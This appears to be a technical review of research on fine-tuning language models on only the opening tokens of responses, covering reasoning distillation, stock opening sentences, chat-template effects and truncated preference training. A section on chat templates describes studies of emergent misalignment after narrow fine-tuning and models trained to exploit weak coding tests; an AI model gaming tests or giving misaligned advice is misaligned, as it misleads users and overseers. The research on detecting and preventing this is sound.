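AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points on that test and 0.8 points in the four-benchmark average. Each model gave a single greedy answer per problem, which is weak evidence for differences of one to three problems. After UPFT on the PRM questions, Llama and Qwen each solved one more AIME problem. That problem accounts for about two-fifths of Llama's average gain and two-thirds of Qwen's. With U-Hard, Qwen went from 16.7% to 26.6% on AIME and the DeepSeek model from 40% to 50%, three more problems each. Those problems account for 2.5 points of Qwen's 3.1-point average gain and 2.5 of the DeepSeek model's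 4.4.

The GPQA scores are hard to interpret because they range from 6.6% to 17.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The models must often have failed to give an answer in a form the scoring accepted, so a higher score could reflect better formatting.

Llama's improvement on GSM8K is more reliable. Its accuracy rose from 82.0% to 85.4%, a gain of about 45 of the 1,319 test problems. SFT on Llama's complete, unfiltered answers reached 83.8%, so 1.8 points of the 3.4-point gain don't depend on training on only the first tokens.

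The comparison with "full" training is also limited because all three models had already been through instruction tuning or training on reasoning traces. The results therefore concern small improvements to tuned models, and they can't show how much training on the opening tokens would help turn a base model into an assistant. The SFT baseline used the model's own answers, including the wrong ones, and Ji and colleagues didn't compare UPFT with SFT on good solutions from a stronger source.

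Complete answers also made up much of UPFT's training text, so it isn't purely opening-only tuning. With U-Hard, Qwen's training examples averaged 68.2 tokens. Since 90% of the examples were openings of at most 32 tokens, openings contributed at most 28.8 tokens to that average, and complete answers made up at least 58% of the text. The same calculation for the DeepSeek model gives at least 79%. If the software averages the loss within each example, openings carry more weight in training than their share of the tokens.

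### Why a model should learn nothing from its own openings

Suppose a model with weights $\theta_0$ samples an opening from its own distribution and then trains on it under the same prompt. At the start of training, the expected gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim p_{\theta_0}} \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c \mid x)\Big|_{\theta_0} = \sum_c p_{\theta_0}(c \mid x)\, \frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(c \mid x)\big|_{\theta_0}}{p_{\theta_0}(c \mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_c p_\theta(c \mid x)\Big|_{\theta_0} = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

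Training on one sampled opening makes it more probable and others less probable. These changes cancel out when averaged over all the openings the model might have sampled. The original model already minimizes the expected loss, which equals the entropy of its openings plus the KL divergence from the original model to the trained one. If training noise moves the model away from that minimum, training on more samples from the original model moves it back on average. This holds for any $k$, so it also applies to complete answers.

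SFT on complete answers behaved much as the argument predicts. It changed the four-benchmark average by between −1.7 and +0.5 points, and raised it in only one of seven runs. Rejection sampling escapes the argument because it selects samples by their outcome. The expected gradient over correct solutions is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(r \mid x) \,\big|\, r \text{ correct}\big] = \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\text{correct} \mid x),$$

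so each step raises the model's probability of solving the question.

UPFT has no such filter, yet it raised the average in all eight runs, by 1.1 to 4.4 points. The results aren't independent, because the runs share models and test problems, and Ji and colleagues chose some settings using MATH-500. Still, random drift would probably have lowered some of the averages, so some feature of the recipe may violate the argument's assumptions.

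Sampling temperature is one possible explanation. Before sampling, software can raise each token's probability to the power $1/\tau$ and renormalise, where $\tau$ is the temperature. A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and a temperature of 1 leaves it unchanged. Ji and colleagues used temperatures of 0.6 and 0.7 in their analyses but don't give one for the training samples. If it was below 1, training would make common openings more common.

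Sharpening helps only when the model's most common opening is also the better one. The invented model from the beginning uses its better opening 10% of the time. If each opening is one token, only about 2.5% of samples at $\tau = 0.6$ would contain the better opening, and a model that learned this distribution would fall from 35% accuracy to about 31%.

Greedy testing makes this explanation even harder to support. Sharpening preserves the tokens' ranking by probability, so a model that matched the sharpened distribution exactly would write the same greedy answers as before. Any gain would have to come from the model matching it inexactly. For instance, an opening the model uses on most questions could spread to questions where another opening had been slightly more probable. Nobody has tested whether this happened.

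The template could also matter. Ji and colleagues write the sampling step as depending only on the question and describe the template as part of training. If the sampling and training prompts differed, the expected gradient could be nonzero, because the model would learn to respond to the template as it normally responds to the plain question. It isn't clear why this should improve answers to benchmark questions that come without the template.

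A similar issue arises at the end of the training text, where SFT software commonly adds a token that marks the end of the response. If that token followed an 8-token opening, the model would learn to stop mid-sentence, at least under the template. This would help explain why UPFT needs some complete answers, since training that left the model's distribution unchanged couldn't make it forget what a full solution looks like.

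Training repeatedly on the same samples can also change a model, because it starts to memorise the particular openings it sampled. UPFT made two passes over PRM and three over LIMO, but only one over U-Hard. U-Hard gave the best averages for both Qwen and the DeepSeek model, so repetition can't be the main cause of those results.

A clean control would be to sample openings at temperature 1, train on them under the same prompt without an end token or complete answers, and repeat the run with several random seeds. If the argument is right, there should be no average gain. Ji and colleagues did not run this test, so the cause of UPFT's improvement remains unknown.

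### Results from a second group

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used UPFT as a baseline for their own method in *Long-Chain Reasoning Distillation via Adaptive Prefix Alignment*. They used 1,000 questions with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and an opening length of 32 tokens. If they took the openings from those solutions, the zero-gradient argument doesn't apply, because DeepSeek-R1 is a different and stronger model from the ones being trained. The table shows average pass@1 on competition mathematics and includes AIME 2025 only for the first two models.

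| Model | Before training | SFT on complete solutions | UPFT | Liu and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 31.8 | 36.0 | 37.3 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.5 | 48.3 | 48.5 | 51.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 21.8 | 23.5 | 27.0 | 31.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.3 | 66.2 | 67.0 | 68.6 |

UPFT again matched or slightly beat training on complete solutions, this time with solutions from a strong teacher. For Qwen2.5-7B, UPFT's lead comes from solving one more problem on each of the two AIME tests, and it did slightly worse on the other two benchmarks.

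Liu and colleagues found that models trained with UPFT wrote much shorter reasoning than the others, which they take as a sign that the models had learned a superficial pattern. But Ji and colleagues report similar response lengths after UPFT and SFT. A model that stops early may do well on easier problems and badly on hard ones. Liu and colleagues also trained models on the first 10% to 90% of each solution. Longer openings generally improved results on AIME and worsened them on MATH-500.

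Their own method finds the shortest opening that the student model judges sufficient to solve the problem. The student then completes the solution, and training uses both parts if the final answer is right. The openings averaged about 4,500 tokens, roughly half of a complete solution, so they contain much of the reasoning. Training on these openings without the completions gave Qwen3-8B an average score of 46.8, slightly below its score before training.

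### Starting from a base model, with a teacher

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes*, came closer to measuring what opening-only tuning can do for a base model. They used on-policy distillation, in which the student model writes a response and a teacher model evaluates each of its tokens. The loss is the KL divergence from student to teacher,

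$$\mathbb{E}_{r \sim p_\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{k} \log \frac{p_\theta(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})}{p_{\text{teacher}}(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})}.$$

The student again trains on its own text, but it can learn from the teacher, whose probabilities determine which tokens become more likely. During training the student generates only the first $k$ tokens of each response, which avoids most of the computation. In tests it generates complete responses of up to 16,384 tokens.

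One student was Qwen3-8B-Base, and the teacher was Qwen3-8B, the tuned version of the same model. The training questions came from OpenThoughts3, a collection of reasoning problems.

| Tokens trained, Qwen3-8B-Base | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 5.2 | 17.6 | 26.5 |
| First 256 | 82.0 | 30.8 | 35.5 | 58.9 |
| First 512 | 84.7 | 33.5 | 35.7 | 60.3 |
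| First 1,024 | 84.1 | 36.5 | 37.1 | 60.5 |
| First 2,048 | 87.1 | 39.2 | 40.0 | 61.3 |
| All | 87.4 | 44.2 | 48.8 | 66.5 |
| Recovery rate, first 256 | 89% | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| Recovery rate, first 2,048 | 99% | 87% | 72% | 87% |

These gains are much larger and better supported than UPFT's. Zhang, Yang and colleagues averaged 16 samples per AIME problem, though they used AIME 2024 to choose which checkpoint to report. Training on 256 tokens took 3.2 hours, compared with 148.3 hours for complete responses. Returns diminish quickly as $k$ grows, but on the harder tests even 2,048 tokens left a clear gap.

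The low starting scores make all these methods look somewhat better than they are. The tests sampled at temperature 1, which hurts a base model more than a tuned one, as the branching factor measurements suggest. A better prompt or less random sampling would probably have raised the base model's 39.0% on MATH-500 considerably.

The results were worse for a smaller student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Training on the first 256 tokens raised its MATH-500 score from 20.1% to 50.0%, a recovery rate of 63%. But its GPQA score fell from 11.2% to 1.0% and its MMLU-Pro score from 9.1% to 1.5%. Training on complete responses raised those two scores to 24.6% and 41.3%. The small model's mismatch with the teacher also grew late in its responses. Zhang, Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model may have too little capacity to improve the start of a response without damaging the rest.

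In the 8-billion-parameter model, the mismatch also shrank beyond the trained tokens, most of all just after them. In *O$^2$PD* (2026), applying a distillation loss to only the first 20% of each response also made the student's likely next tokens overlap more with the teacher's throughout the rest. Training on the opening thus changed how the models continue, so the recovery rates in the table may be much higher than a changed opening alone would achieve.

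Zhang, Yang and colleagues also trained on 1,024-token windows from different parts of the response. After 30 training steps, the 8-billion-parameter student scored 34.8% on AIME 2024 with the first window, 16.0% with the second, 15.8% with the third, 22.5% with the fourth and 23.8% with the last 1,024 tokens. Training on the full response gave 40.0%. Every window improved on the untrained model's 5.2%, so later tokens also carry some useful signal, but the first window helped much more than any other.

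The reason early tokens work so well is less clear. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found the largest differences between student and teacher in the early tokens, and suggest that the student is worse at planning a solution than at carrying it out. Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?*, instead argue that the teacher's feedback becomes less reliable as the student's text drifts from what the teacher would generate.

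Truncation was tested on two 1.5-billion-parameter students already trained for reasoning. Training on the first 10% of the maximum response length gave one student an average of 53.3%, compared with 54.8% for complete responses, and the other 74.1%, compared with 73.0%. With 25%, both students did at least as well as with complete responses. Training on complete responses may therefore not show the best result distillation can achieve, because some of the extra supervision is bad.

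The source of the training text also matters. Zhang, Yang and colleagues repeated the 256-token experiment with responses written by another model. Minimising the KL divergence from student to teacher brought only slight gains, and minimising it from teacher to student often left the student worse than the base model. The teacher-to-student version is the closest to ordinary SFT, which also trains the model on text it didn't write. A likely reason for the poor results is that the student was trained on openings it seldom writes itself, but not on how to continue them.

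### The missing sweep over opening length

No published study seems to have trained a base model on general instruction data with the SFT loss limited to the first $k$ response tokens, and varied $k$ up to the full response. Such an experiment would directly measure how much of the effect of instruction tuning comes from the opening tokens. The nearest work differs in the data or the training method. *Recursive Offline Distillation via Entropy Gain Sampling and Answer Mixing* (2026) varied how much of a reasoning trace to keep, but its range of 3,072 to 24,000 characters is far longer than a few tokens. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) truncated preference data for DPO, and *Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Prefix Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Zhao and colleagues) applied RL to the first $k$ tokens of maths solutions.

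The distillation results don't show how this experiment would turn out. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested only reasoning tasks, and they note that their method assumes a base model that can already follow instructions and produce a valid format. They also warn that training on the opening of a response may neglect behavior that appears later, such as self-correction or a late refusal.

Stopping would be particularly difficult to learn from general instruction data, because the truncated loss never includes the token that ends a response longer than $k$ tokens. In Hewitt and colleagues' adapter, the most important of the three rules was the one that made stopping more likely. A model trained only on openings might begin like an assistant and then fail to stop, and its low score would be a poor measure of the quality of the text before the point where it should have stopped. To separate the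 two problems, the experiment would need either a fixed stopping rule for every $k$ or a loss that also covers the final token.

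## Stock opening sentences and template tokens in training data

Researchers can also train on whole responses and vary only the boilerplate around them. This boilerplate can be a stock opening sentence that the model may learn to produce, such as one starting with "Certainly!", or the fixed chat-format tokens that it is given before every response. Developers usually delete the opening sentences when they clean SFT data, and there is only weak evidence that keeping them helps. There is better evidence that narrow fine-tuning can store much of its effect in how a model processes its chat format.

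### Keeping the stock sentences

Tomar, Nakov and Wang, in *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?*, fine-tuned three models that DeepSeek trained on reasoning from its larger R1 model. They used separate training sets of 617 to 1,000 examples for maths, safety, coding and factual questions. GPT-4.1 first rewrote each response as step-by-step reasoning and an answer, with no introduction. The researchers then added one of five stock opening sentences to 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the examples and trained a separate model on each version. One was "Certainly! Here's a clear and logically structured explanation with deep reasoning."

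The table compares the two extremes. The first three rows give the percentage of harmful prompts that received a safe response (Safe@1), and the remaining rows give accuracy.

| Test | 8B: 0% | 8B: 100% | 7B: 0% | 7B: 100% | 1.5B: 0% | 1.5B: 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 60.0 | 64.4 | 60.4 | 62.4 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| StrongReject | 36.0 | 41.0 | 23.0 | 26.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| JailbreakBench | 53.3 | 61.0 | 50.3 | 55.3 | 44.7 | 48.7 |
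| GSM8K | 65.7 | 72.3 | 87.7 | 88.0 | 55.0 | 51.7 |
| MATH-500 | 70.7 | 69.7 | 78.3 | 78.7 | 48.7 | 46.3 |
| MBPP (coding) | 49.5 | 50.0 | 45.0 | 37.5 | 31.0 | 30.0 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 64.0 | 61.0 | 70.7 | 71.3 | 17.7 | 17.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 39.5 | 36.0 | 20.0 | 23.5 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 56.5 | 47.5 | 43.5 | 39.0 | 31.5 | 23.5 |

The headline gains of up to 6% on adversarial safety tests and 7% on GSM8K are in percentage points, and both come from the 8-billion-parameter model. Its WildJailbreak score rose from 60.0% to 66.0% when half the examples had a stock sentence, and its GSM8K accuracy rose from 65.7% to 72.3% when all of them did. Each is a relative gain of about 10%, while the smallest model did not improve on either test.

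Chance could explain much of this. With 300 GSM8K problems, the standard error of the difference between two models is nearly 4 points, and with WildJailbreak's 200 prompts it is nearly 5. Each setting also had only one training run. Every 8-billion-parameter model trained with stock sentences scored above the 0% run on GSM8K and below it on MATH-500, but the 0% run may just have happened to do badly on GSM8K and well on MATH-500.

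Adding stock sentences had more consistent effects on two benchmarks. It raised all three models' JailbreakBench scores at every proportion, by 3 to 8 points, and lowered their multiple-choice TruthfulQA scores every time, by 2 to 9 points. Tomar and colleagues suggest that the sentences push a model towards structured explanation, which helps with maths and refusals but hinders concise code and factual recall.

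The safety gains are still puzzling, because "Certainly!" normally introduces an answer, not a refusal. The study doesn't report how often the trained models wrote the stock sentences, so we can't tell whether the sentences affected the answers directly. It also didn't test whether the models refused more harmless requests.

### High loss as an explanation

Tomar and colleagues propose that the stock sentences matter because they are hard to predict. A token to which the model gives a low probability $p$ has a high SFT loss, $-\log p$. They argue that a high loss produces a large gradient, which would let a few tokens dominate the weight update. In the maths data, the average loss was 12.60 for "Certainly" and 11.22 for "revised", compared with 2.07 across all tokens.

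These losses show that the model assigned the sentences low probability, but high loss did not always come with a benefit. "Certainly" also had a loss of 10.82 in the coding data and 9.52 in the factual data, where the stock sentences brought no clear gain or did harm.

One comparison in the study comes close to a causal test. The researchers trained a second set of maths models with stock sentences that contained an extra word, usually "revised". If high-loss tokens were responsible for the gains, this word should have increased them. Averaged over the three proportions, GSM8K accuracy was instead lower with the extra word, at 69.4% versus 70.6% for the 8-billion-parameter model and 86.0% versus 88.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

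A high loss doesn't bring a proportionally large gradient either. The loss grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero, but the gradient with respect to the logits stays roughly proportional to $1-p$, by the bounds given earlier for refusal tokens. A token with a loss of 12.60 therefore has six times the loss of a token at 2.07 but at most 1.6 times the gradient. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) found that the gradient over all of a model's weights was also roughly proportional to $1-p$. Tomar and colleagues logged gradient norms during training but report only losses.

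Large gradients are not necessarily useful either. In *ProFit*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ignored the loss on tokens to which the model currently gave a low probability. Qwen3-4B-Base trained this way averaged 52.3% on five benchmarks, compared with 41.4% for ordinary SFT. The gain for Llama-3.1-8B was only 0.3 points. Training on *only* the low-probability tokens did worse than ordinary SFT. Most of those tokens were interchangeable wording, much like the wording of a stock sentence.

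*LookAhead Tuning* (2025), which Tomar and colleagues cite as motivation, doesn't support the high-loss explanation either. During fine-tuning, it adds the first few tokens of the answer to the instruction, which should make those tokens easier to predict. The method preserved the model's safety well, probably because training then did less to change how responses begin.

Tomar and colleagues describe the stock sentences as the beginnings of responses, but their formula for building the data attaches them to the prompt and leaves the response unchanged. If the loss covered only the responses, it would exclude the stock sentences, and the proposed explanation couldn't apply.

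If the loss did cover the stock sentences, the models hardly learned them. A loss of 12.60 corresponds to a probability of about three in a million. "Certainly" begins four of the five sentences, so a model that had learned this pattern would give the word a probability of 80%, which corresponds to a loss of 0.22.

The loss analysis therefore shows at most a correlation. A causal test would keep the stock sentences in the training text but exclude them from the loss. A further control would use equally surprising sentences unrelated to reasoning.

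### Behavior attached to the chat template

Chat software wraps each message in a template, a fixed set of tokens that marks where the system prompt, the user's message and the assistant's response begin. The same tokens appear in every training example and every later conversation. These tokens may help explain emergent misalignment, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) produced emergent misalignment by training a model on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice.

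*The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* (Zhao, Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2026) proposes that fine-tuning changes how the model processes the template, and that the new behavior carries over to every query because every query includes the template.

Their test uses the model's KV cache. When a transformer processes a token, each attention layer computes two vectors for it, a key and a value. The key helps determine how strongly later tokens attend to that token, and the value supplies the information they take from it. The cache stores these vectors so that they don't have to be computed again. In a standard transformer, earlier tokens affect the processing of later ones only through these vectors.

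Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, describe how Zhao, Wu, Arora and colleagues replaced the keys and values at every position before the user's query in misaligned fine-tuned models with those from the original model. This restored aligned behavior, even though the models still used their fine-tuned weights to process the query and generate the response. The same replacement made a model trained to give terse answers write long ones again.

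A token's key and value depend only on that token and the text before it, so with a fixed system prompt, the keys and values of the tokens before the user's query are the same for every query. They work much like the trained vectors in Li and Liang's prefix-tuning, except that ordinary fine-tuning produces them as a side effect. This can happen even if the loss covers only the response, because gradients pass back through attention to the earlier tokens.

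The proposed remedy is regularized fine-tuning, which adds a penalty to keep the keys and values at the template positions close to the original model's, while the rest of the model can still learn the task. This reduced the unwanted spread of the trained behavior.

*Semantic Adapter Routing with Fine-Tuning Task Embeddings* (2026) offers further evidence that fine-tuning affects the model before it has read a query. Across 23 fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B, the median probability of the first token of the fine-tuning prompt, measured at the tag that opens the user's turn, rose from 3.65% to 99.99%.

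### Which behaviors the template can carry

Loos and Eberle tested 12 narrow fine-tuning tasks on three instruction-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They ran the original model over the fine-tuned model's cache to test whether that cache is enough to produce the new behavior, and ran the fine-tuned model over the original cache to test whether the behavior depends on the fine-tuned model's cache.

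The answer varied with what the model had learned:

- **Conventions**, such as always answering in German or refusing every request, mostly moved with the prompt's cache. The original model adopted them when it read the fine-tuned cache, and the fine-tuned model mostly lost them when it read the original one.
- **Dispositions**, such as misalignment and agreeing with false claims, also moved to a large extent, but often only when the exchange included the last prompt token or the generated tokens. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model gave none by itself and 4.8% when the fine-tuned model supplied the cache for the prompt and the response.
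- **Capabilities**, such as extracting records in an exact format, mostly did not move. The fine-tuned model usually kept them when it read the original prompt cache, so they depended on the fine-tuned weights during generation.

The original model chose every token of its response, including the first, with its own weights, so a ready-made opening doesn't explain these results. Loos and Eberle conclude that the changed cache activates behavior the original model can already produce. They don't rule out that a cache can carry a new skill, since other researchers have trained caches specifically for reasoning and matched fine-tuning.

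They also extended the exchange one token at a time. At each step they calculated

$$s = \frac{D_{\text{orig}}}{D_{\text{orig}} + D_{\text{tuned}}},$$

where the two terms are the average KL divergences of the patched model's predictions from those of the original and the fine-tuned model. A score of 0 means that it predicts like the original model and 1 that it predicts like the fine-tuned one. In Qwen2.5, the score rose sharply at a few tokens of the system prompt and template, while the user's own words made little difference. Qwen3.5 has no default system prompt. For conventions and dispositions, its score was still between 0.02 and 0.17 at the end of the user's message, and nearly all of the change came in the nine template tokens after it.

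The fine-tuned model depends less on its cache when it is trained at a higher learning rate. Loos and Eberle mainly used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. At that rate, Qwen2.5 stopped answering in German when it read the original prompt cache. It still answered in German 64% of the time at $10^{-4}$ and 86% of the time at $2 \times 10^{-4}$.

Updating all the weights had a similar effect at lower learning rates. At a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$, the fully tuned model answered in German 97% of the time when using the original model's cache, while the original model did so only 21% of the time when using the tuned model's cache. The behavior thus came mostly from how the model processed the prompt after light training, and also from how it generated the response after stronger training.

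The token positions that matter most also depend on how broadly a behavior spreads. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained models to mention goblins or to exploit weak coding tests, using a different system prompt for each model. They then restored the original model's internal states in one layer at a time. Restoring the states at the system prompt and the tokens that open the user's turn tended to remove more of a behavior that was largely confined to its training prompt. For behaviors that spread to other prompts, the tokens that open the assistant's turn tended to matter more.

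This seems to conflict with the piggyback result, in which restoring only the positions before the query stopped a behavior that had spread widely. The two findings may still be compatible, because the tokens that open the assistant's turn attend to those earlier positions.

Methods other than constraining the template can also prevent misalignment from spreading. Ustaomeroglu and Qu identified internal features that control misalignment and penalised their growth at the response tokens only. This cut emergent misalignment by an average of 93% across six training subjects. Incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points, and performance on the training task fell by about 4% in relative terms.

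With longer training, however, the misalignment came back. Loos and Eberle report that restoring the original model's states at the prompt positions then reduced it, which suggests that part of the misalignment had moved to positions the penalty did not cover.

### Text the model writes and text it reads

A stock sentence and a template can both influence everything that follows, but they need different tests. Prefilling a stock sentence should help a model that was never trained on it if the benefit comes from the words themselves. This test doesn't work for a template when fine-tuning has changed how the model processes it. Giving the original model the same text won't reproduce the effect, because the difference is in the internal vectors.

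Suppose a tuned and an untuned model are prefilled with the same opening, and the tuned model continues it better. Tuning may have improved how the model predicts the later tokens, or it may only have changed the template tokens' cached keys and values, which the model attends to throughout the response. Swapping the template's cache between the models as well would separate these possibilities.

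Tuning only the opening could also store part of its effect in the template tokens, because a loss on even eight response tokens sends gradients back to the tokens before them. This might explain the XSTest results of the model that Jeung and colleagues trained to open with a safety sentence. The model made far more errors than its more frequent use of the sentence could account for. If this explanation is right, running the model with the original template cache should remove many of its unnecessary refusals.

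## Preference training on truncated answers

In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Xuan Qi, Jiahao Qiu and colleagues trained reward models and DPO models on only the first 50%, 40%, 33% or 25% of the preferred and rejected responses in preference data. Training on the first half often worked about as well as training on full responses, though half a response is far more text than the first few tokens.

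### The truncated loss

Let $r_{\le k}$ be the first $k$ tokens of a response. The truncated DPO loss is $-\log \sigma(\beta M_k)$, with

$$M_k = \log \frac{p_\theta(r^+_{\le k} \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(r^+_{\le k} \mid x)} - \log \frac{p_\theta(r^-_{\le k} \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(r^-_{\le k} \mid x)}.$$

This is the ordinary DPO loss, with the margin $M_k$ computed from only the first $k$ tokens. The formula uses the same $k$ for both responses, but the experiments keep a percentage of the original length.

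The gradient of the loss is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta M_k)\,\nabla_\theta M_k$. Truncation removes the tokens after position $k$ from the margin, so they no longer affect the weights directly. It also changes the factor $\sigma(-\beta M_k)$, which shrinks as the margin grows. In ordinary DPO, a large difference late in the two responses can shrink this factor and weaken the training of the early tokens, whereas in truncated DPO only the retained tokens affect it. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (Oi, Ukai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the effect of late tokens on the training of early ones in another way, by applying $\sigma$ to the margin of each token or segment separately and adding up the losses.

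The preference label stays the same after truncation, even if the reason for it was in the deleted part. Xuan Qi and colleagues illustrate their method with the question of whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger. Both responses give their answer in the first sentence, so cutting the rest loses little. Truncation would remove the error in an example from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026), where a model asked for the first ten Fibonacci numbers writes 10 instead of 8 in seventh place. The first half of this list is identical to the first half of the correct one, so $M_k$ would be zero whatever the weights are, and the model would learn nothing from the pair.

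### Reward models trained on partial responses

A reward model assigns a response a score $s$, and training minimises $-\log \sigma(s(x, r^+) - s(x, r^-))$. Xuan Qi and colleagues trained the 2-billion-parameter model gemma-2b-it this way on four data sets. They tested it on RewardBench, where the model is correct if it scores the better of two complete responses higher, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. People wrote the responses in SHP, the last data set in the table.

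| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85% | 75.88% | 76.35% | 70.00% | 69.92% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91% | 73.27% | 71.94% | 70.18% | 63.55% |
| RLHFlow | 65.96% | 72.16% | 69.71% | 62.44% | 55.62% |
| SHP | 70.08% | 70.56% | 69.89% | 68.82% | 67.12% |

Training on the first 40% of each response matched or nearly matched training on full responses. The results at 25% varied much more. Training on the first 25% kept 85% of full training's accuracy gain over guessing (50%) with SHP, 77% with Skywork, 57% with UltraFeedback and 35% with RLHFlow.

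The overall scores varied less than the scores in RewardBench's four categories. With 40% of the Skywork text, accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. The six-point overall gain with half of the RLHFlow text came entirely from reasoning, which rose from 59.8% to 83.7%. With 33% of the text, reasoning accuracy fell back to 62.5%. Xuan Qi and colleagues suggest that truncation removes noise from the data, but they don't explain why this would help reasoning so much more than chat. They report a single score per setting, so some of these changes may come from chance differences between training runs.

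The smallest differences also depend on how the category scores are combined. The published totals are not plain averages, and the study doesn't give the weights. With plain averages, the Skywork score at 40% falls from 75.93% to 75.15% instead of rising, and the UltraFeedback score at 50% rises from 71.12% to 72.65% instead of falling.

In a second test, which included shorter excerpts, the researchers trained separate reward models on UltraFeedback's ratings for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Average accuracy was 88% with either the full response or its first half, 79.5% with the first fifth and 70.5% with the first tenth.

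Truncation mattered even less in SHP, where people wrote the responses, than in the other data sets, which contain text from language models. The results therefore can't be explained entirely by the fact that language models write from left to right, which might settle the quality of their responses early.

### DPO on partial responses

The researchers used DPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the Skywork data. They then used GPT-4o to compare the trained model's answers on AlpacaEval 2 with a baseline model's.

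| DPO training data | Win rate, corrected for length | Recovery rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.45% | – | 22.37% |
| Full responses | 24.90% | 100% | 23.92% |
| First 50% | 25.19% | 108% | 24.15% |
| First 40% | 24.85% | 99% | 23.57% |
| First 33% | 23.51% | 60% | 23.43% |
| First 25% | 21.13% | −9% | 20.96% |

Full DPO gained only 3.45 points over a model that was already an assistant, which makes the recovery rates unstable. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.5 points. The differences between training on full responses and on 50% or 40% of each response could easily be due to chance.

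When each response was truncated to a quarter of its length, the gain disappeared. A quarter of a 400-token response is 100 tokens, many times the eight-token openings that Ji and colleagues used for fine-tuning. The DPO results therefore don't support training on only a handful of tokens.

### Letting the DPO model write only the opening

A decoding test comes closer to isolating the opening. It used a Llama-3-8B model trained with several rounds of DPO and, as the reference, the SFT model from before those rounds. Xuan Qi and colleagues combined the two models in three ways:

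- **Length-control decoding** samples the first $t$ tokens from the DPO model and the rest from the reference model.
- **KL-threshold decoding** compares the two next-token distributions at every position. It samples from the DPO model where their KL divergence exceeds a threshold $b$, and from the reference model elsewhere.
- **Mixing**, the baseline, samples every token from a distribution proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}\,(p_{\text{DPO}}/p_{\text{ref}})^a$. This is the reference model at $a = 0$ and the DPO model at $a = 1$.

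They varied $t$, $b$ and $a$ over 1,000 instructions. For each setting, they recorded the average score from a separate reward model and the total KL divergence from the reference model. Preference training usually aims for a high reward at a low divergence, because a model that drifts far from its reference may exploit flaws in the reward model.

Under length control, only the first $t$ positions add to the total divergence, because the reference model generates all later tokens. A better opening can still raise the continuation's reward.

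Length control and the KL threshold both achieved higher reward than mixing at a given divergence. The divergence between the DPO and reference models was highest at the start of the response and fell over later tokens. These results are good evidence that the DPO model's early tokens improve what the reference model writes next.

The researchers don't list the rewards for individual values of $t$, so the test doesn't establish how short the opening can be. The KL threshold can also bring in the DPO model at any position, and its success supports intervening wherever the two models' predictions differ, not just at the start. The reward model came from the same research project as the DPO model, so the two may share some preferences.

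### Where the information lies

The second half of a response may contain as much information as the first, even if training on the first half is enough. If one response comes from a better writer, it may be better throughout, and either half could identify it. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes such pairs, with preferred responses from a 32-billion-parameter model and rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Training on only the second halves would test this explanation, but Xuan Qi and colleagues did not try it.

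Nikulkov used the same Skywork data and confirmed that the first half of a response is informative. An ordinary reward model learns to produce a meaningful score only at the last token. Halfway through the responses, such models' scores were higher for the preferred one 48% to 60% of the time. Nikulkov added two penalties to the training loss, one on the gap between each intermediate score and the final score, and one on jumps between neighbouring scores. With these penalties, the intermediate scores approximate the expected final score given the text so far.

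With this training, a 32-billion-parameter model was right in 88.9% of cases halfway through the response and 93.6% at the end. For an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, the figures were 74.3% and 90.4%, so the later text helped it a lot. Nikulkov cautions that an intermediate score predicts how the response will turn out rather than measuring the quality of its first part. Style alone could reveal enough for a good prediction.

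Xuan Qi and colleagues found something similar when they used a DPO model as the judge. They scored the start of each response by how much more probable it was under the DPO model than under its reference model. Agreement with the Skywork labels was already high for short openings, but it kept improving as they included more text.

Length is another possible cue. *Olmo 3* reports that preferred responses are often significantly longer than rejected ones, and its developers limited the difference to 100 tokens in part of their data. Cutting every response by the same percentage can weaken this cue without removing it. For example, halving a preferred response of 600 tokens and a rejected one of 400 leaves 300 and 200, a smaller gap, but the preferred response is still 1.5 times as long.

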